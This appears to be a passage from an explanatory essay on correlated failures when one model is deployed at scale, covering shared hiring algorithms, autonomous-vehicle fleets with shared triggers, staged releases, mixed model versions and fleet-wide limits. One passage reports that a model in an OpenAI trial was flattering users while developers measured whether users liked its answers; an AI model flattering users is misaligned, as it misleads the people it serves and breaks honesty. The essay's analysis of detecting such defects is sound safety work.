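Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each ends up with 1.236, less than the 1.241 it would have had with separate evaluators. If the shared ranking underrates the best candidate, the firm that hires later has no second opinion that might correct the mistake. The loss here is tiny and depends on how accurate the algorithm is and what kind of mistakes it makes. A much better algorithm would leave both firms better off.

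*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examines whether different systems' mistakes fall on the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three will reject one good applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model on the same application, all three will reject one in 10, and the ratio is 100. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio, while sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects.

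The same concentration can occur on the road. If a model fails to detect most people in wheelchairs, the fleet's failures may be spread evenly over the year and still fall on the same few people. The rate per vehicle and the daily count would not reveal this, so the operator has to count failures by the kind of person affected.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives an update to a small part of the fleet, watches for problems and then extends it. This is more likely to reveal a failure if cars meet the trigger separately than if the trigger is shared. In the fleet of 10,000, a trial with 100 cars for 30 days gives 3,000 vehicle-days. If the cars meet the trigger separately, the trial has a 26 percent chance of producing at least one failure, and with 1,000 cars the chance is 95 percent. If the trigger is shared, the chance is 0.3 percent with any number of cars, because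 the trial lasts only 30 days.

To prepare for shared triggers, developers have to create them, however many cars they put on the road. For example, they can simulate a citywide power cut with every car and a realistic number of remote staff.

For a staged release to help, someone also has to recognise the failure. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach broad deployment, and the first known school-bus case came after that. The model in OpenAI's trial was already flattering users, but OpenAI was measuring whether they liked the answers. A staged release would have caught either defect only if the developers had been checking for that behaviour during the trial.

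### Mixed versions and fleet limits

An operator could also run different models in different cars. If two models each ran in 5,000 cars, and each had a separate trigger that made all its copies fail, the fleet would have 5,000 failures in one day about once every 14 years. It would still average one failure a day, but the worst day would have half as many failures. However, the operator would have to test and maintain two models, and models from different developers still share many mistakes. Two successive versions from one developer probably share more. Keeping the previous version ready for use is cheaper, and it let OpenAI withdraw its update in about a day.

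The operator can set limits on the whole fleet without knowing the defect in advance. It can cap the number of cars in a district based on how many the remote staff could help at once, or close a route to all cars after several have had trouble there. In the example with separate triggers, five or more failures would happen on the same day by chance only about once in nine months, so restricting the fleet after five failures in a day would seldom interrupt service needlessly. For a construction site, a stricter rule could close the road after the first car enters the site.

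Regulators could set a target for the whole fleet as well as for each vehicle. For example, they might allow an operator to have more than 50 cars stuck at once in a city at most once in ten years. Such a target would be hard to verify by testing, for the same reason that three years without an incident prove so little, but it would make operators analyse what their cars have in common.

The order to stop also reaches every copy, so it needs the same analysis. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. If every car had stopped where it was, the order would have added hundreds of obstacles to streets that ambulances were already struggling to get through.
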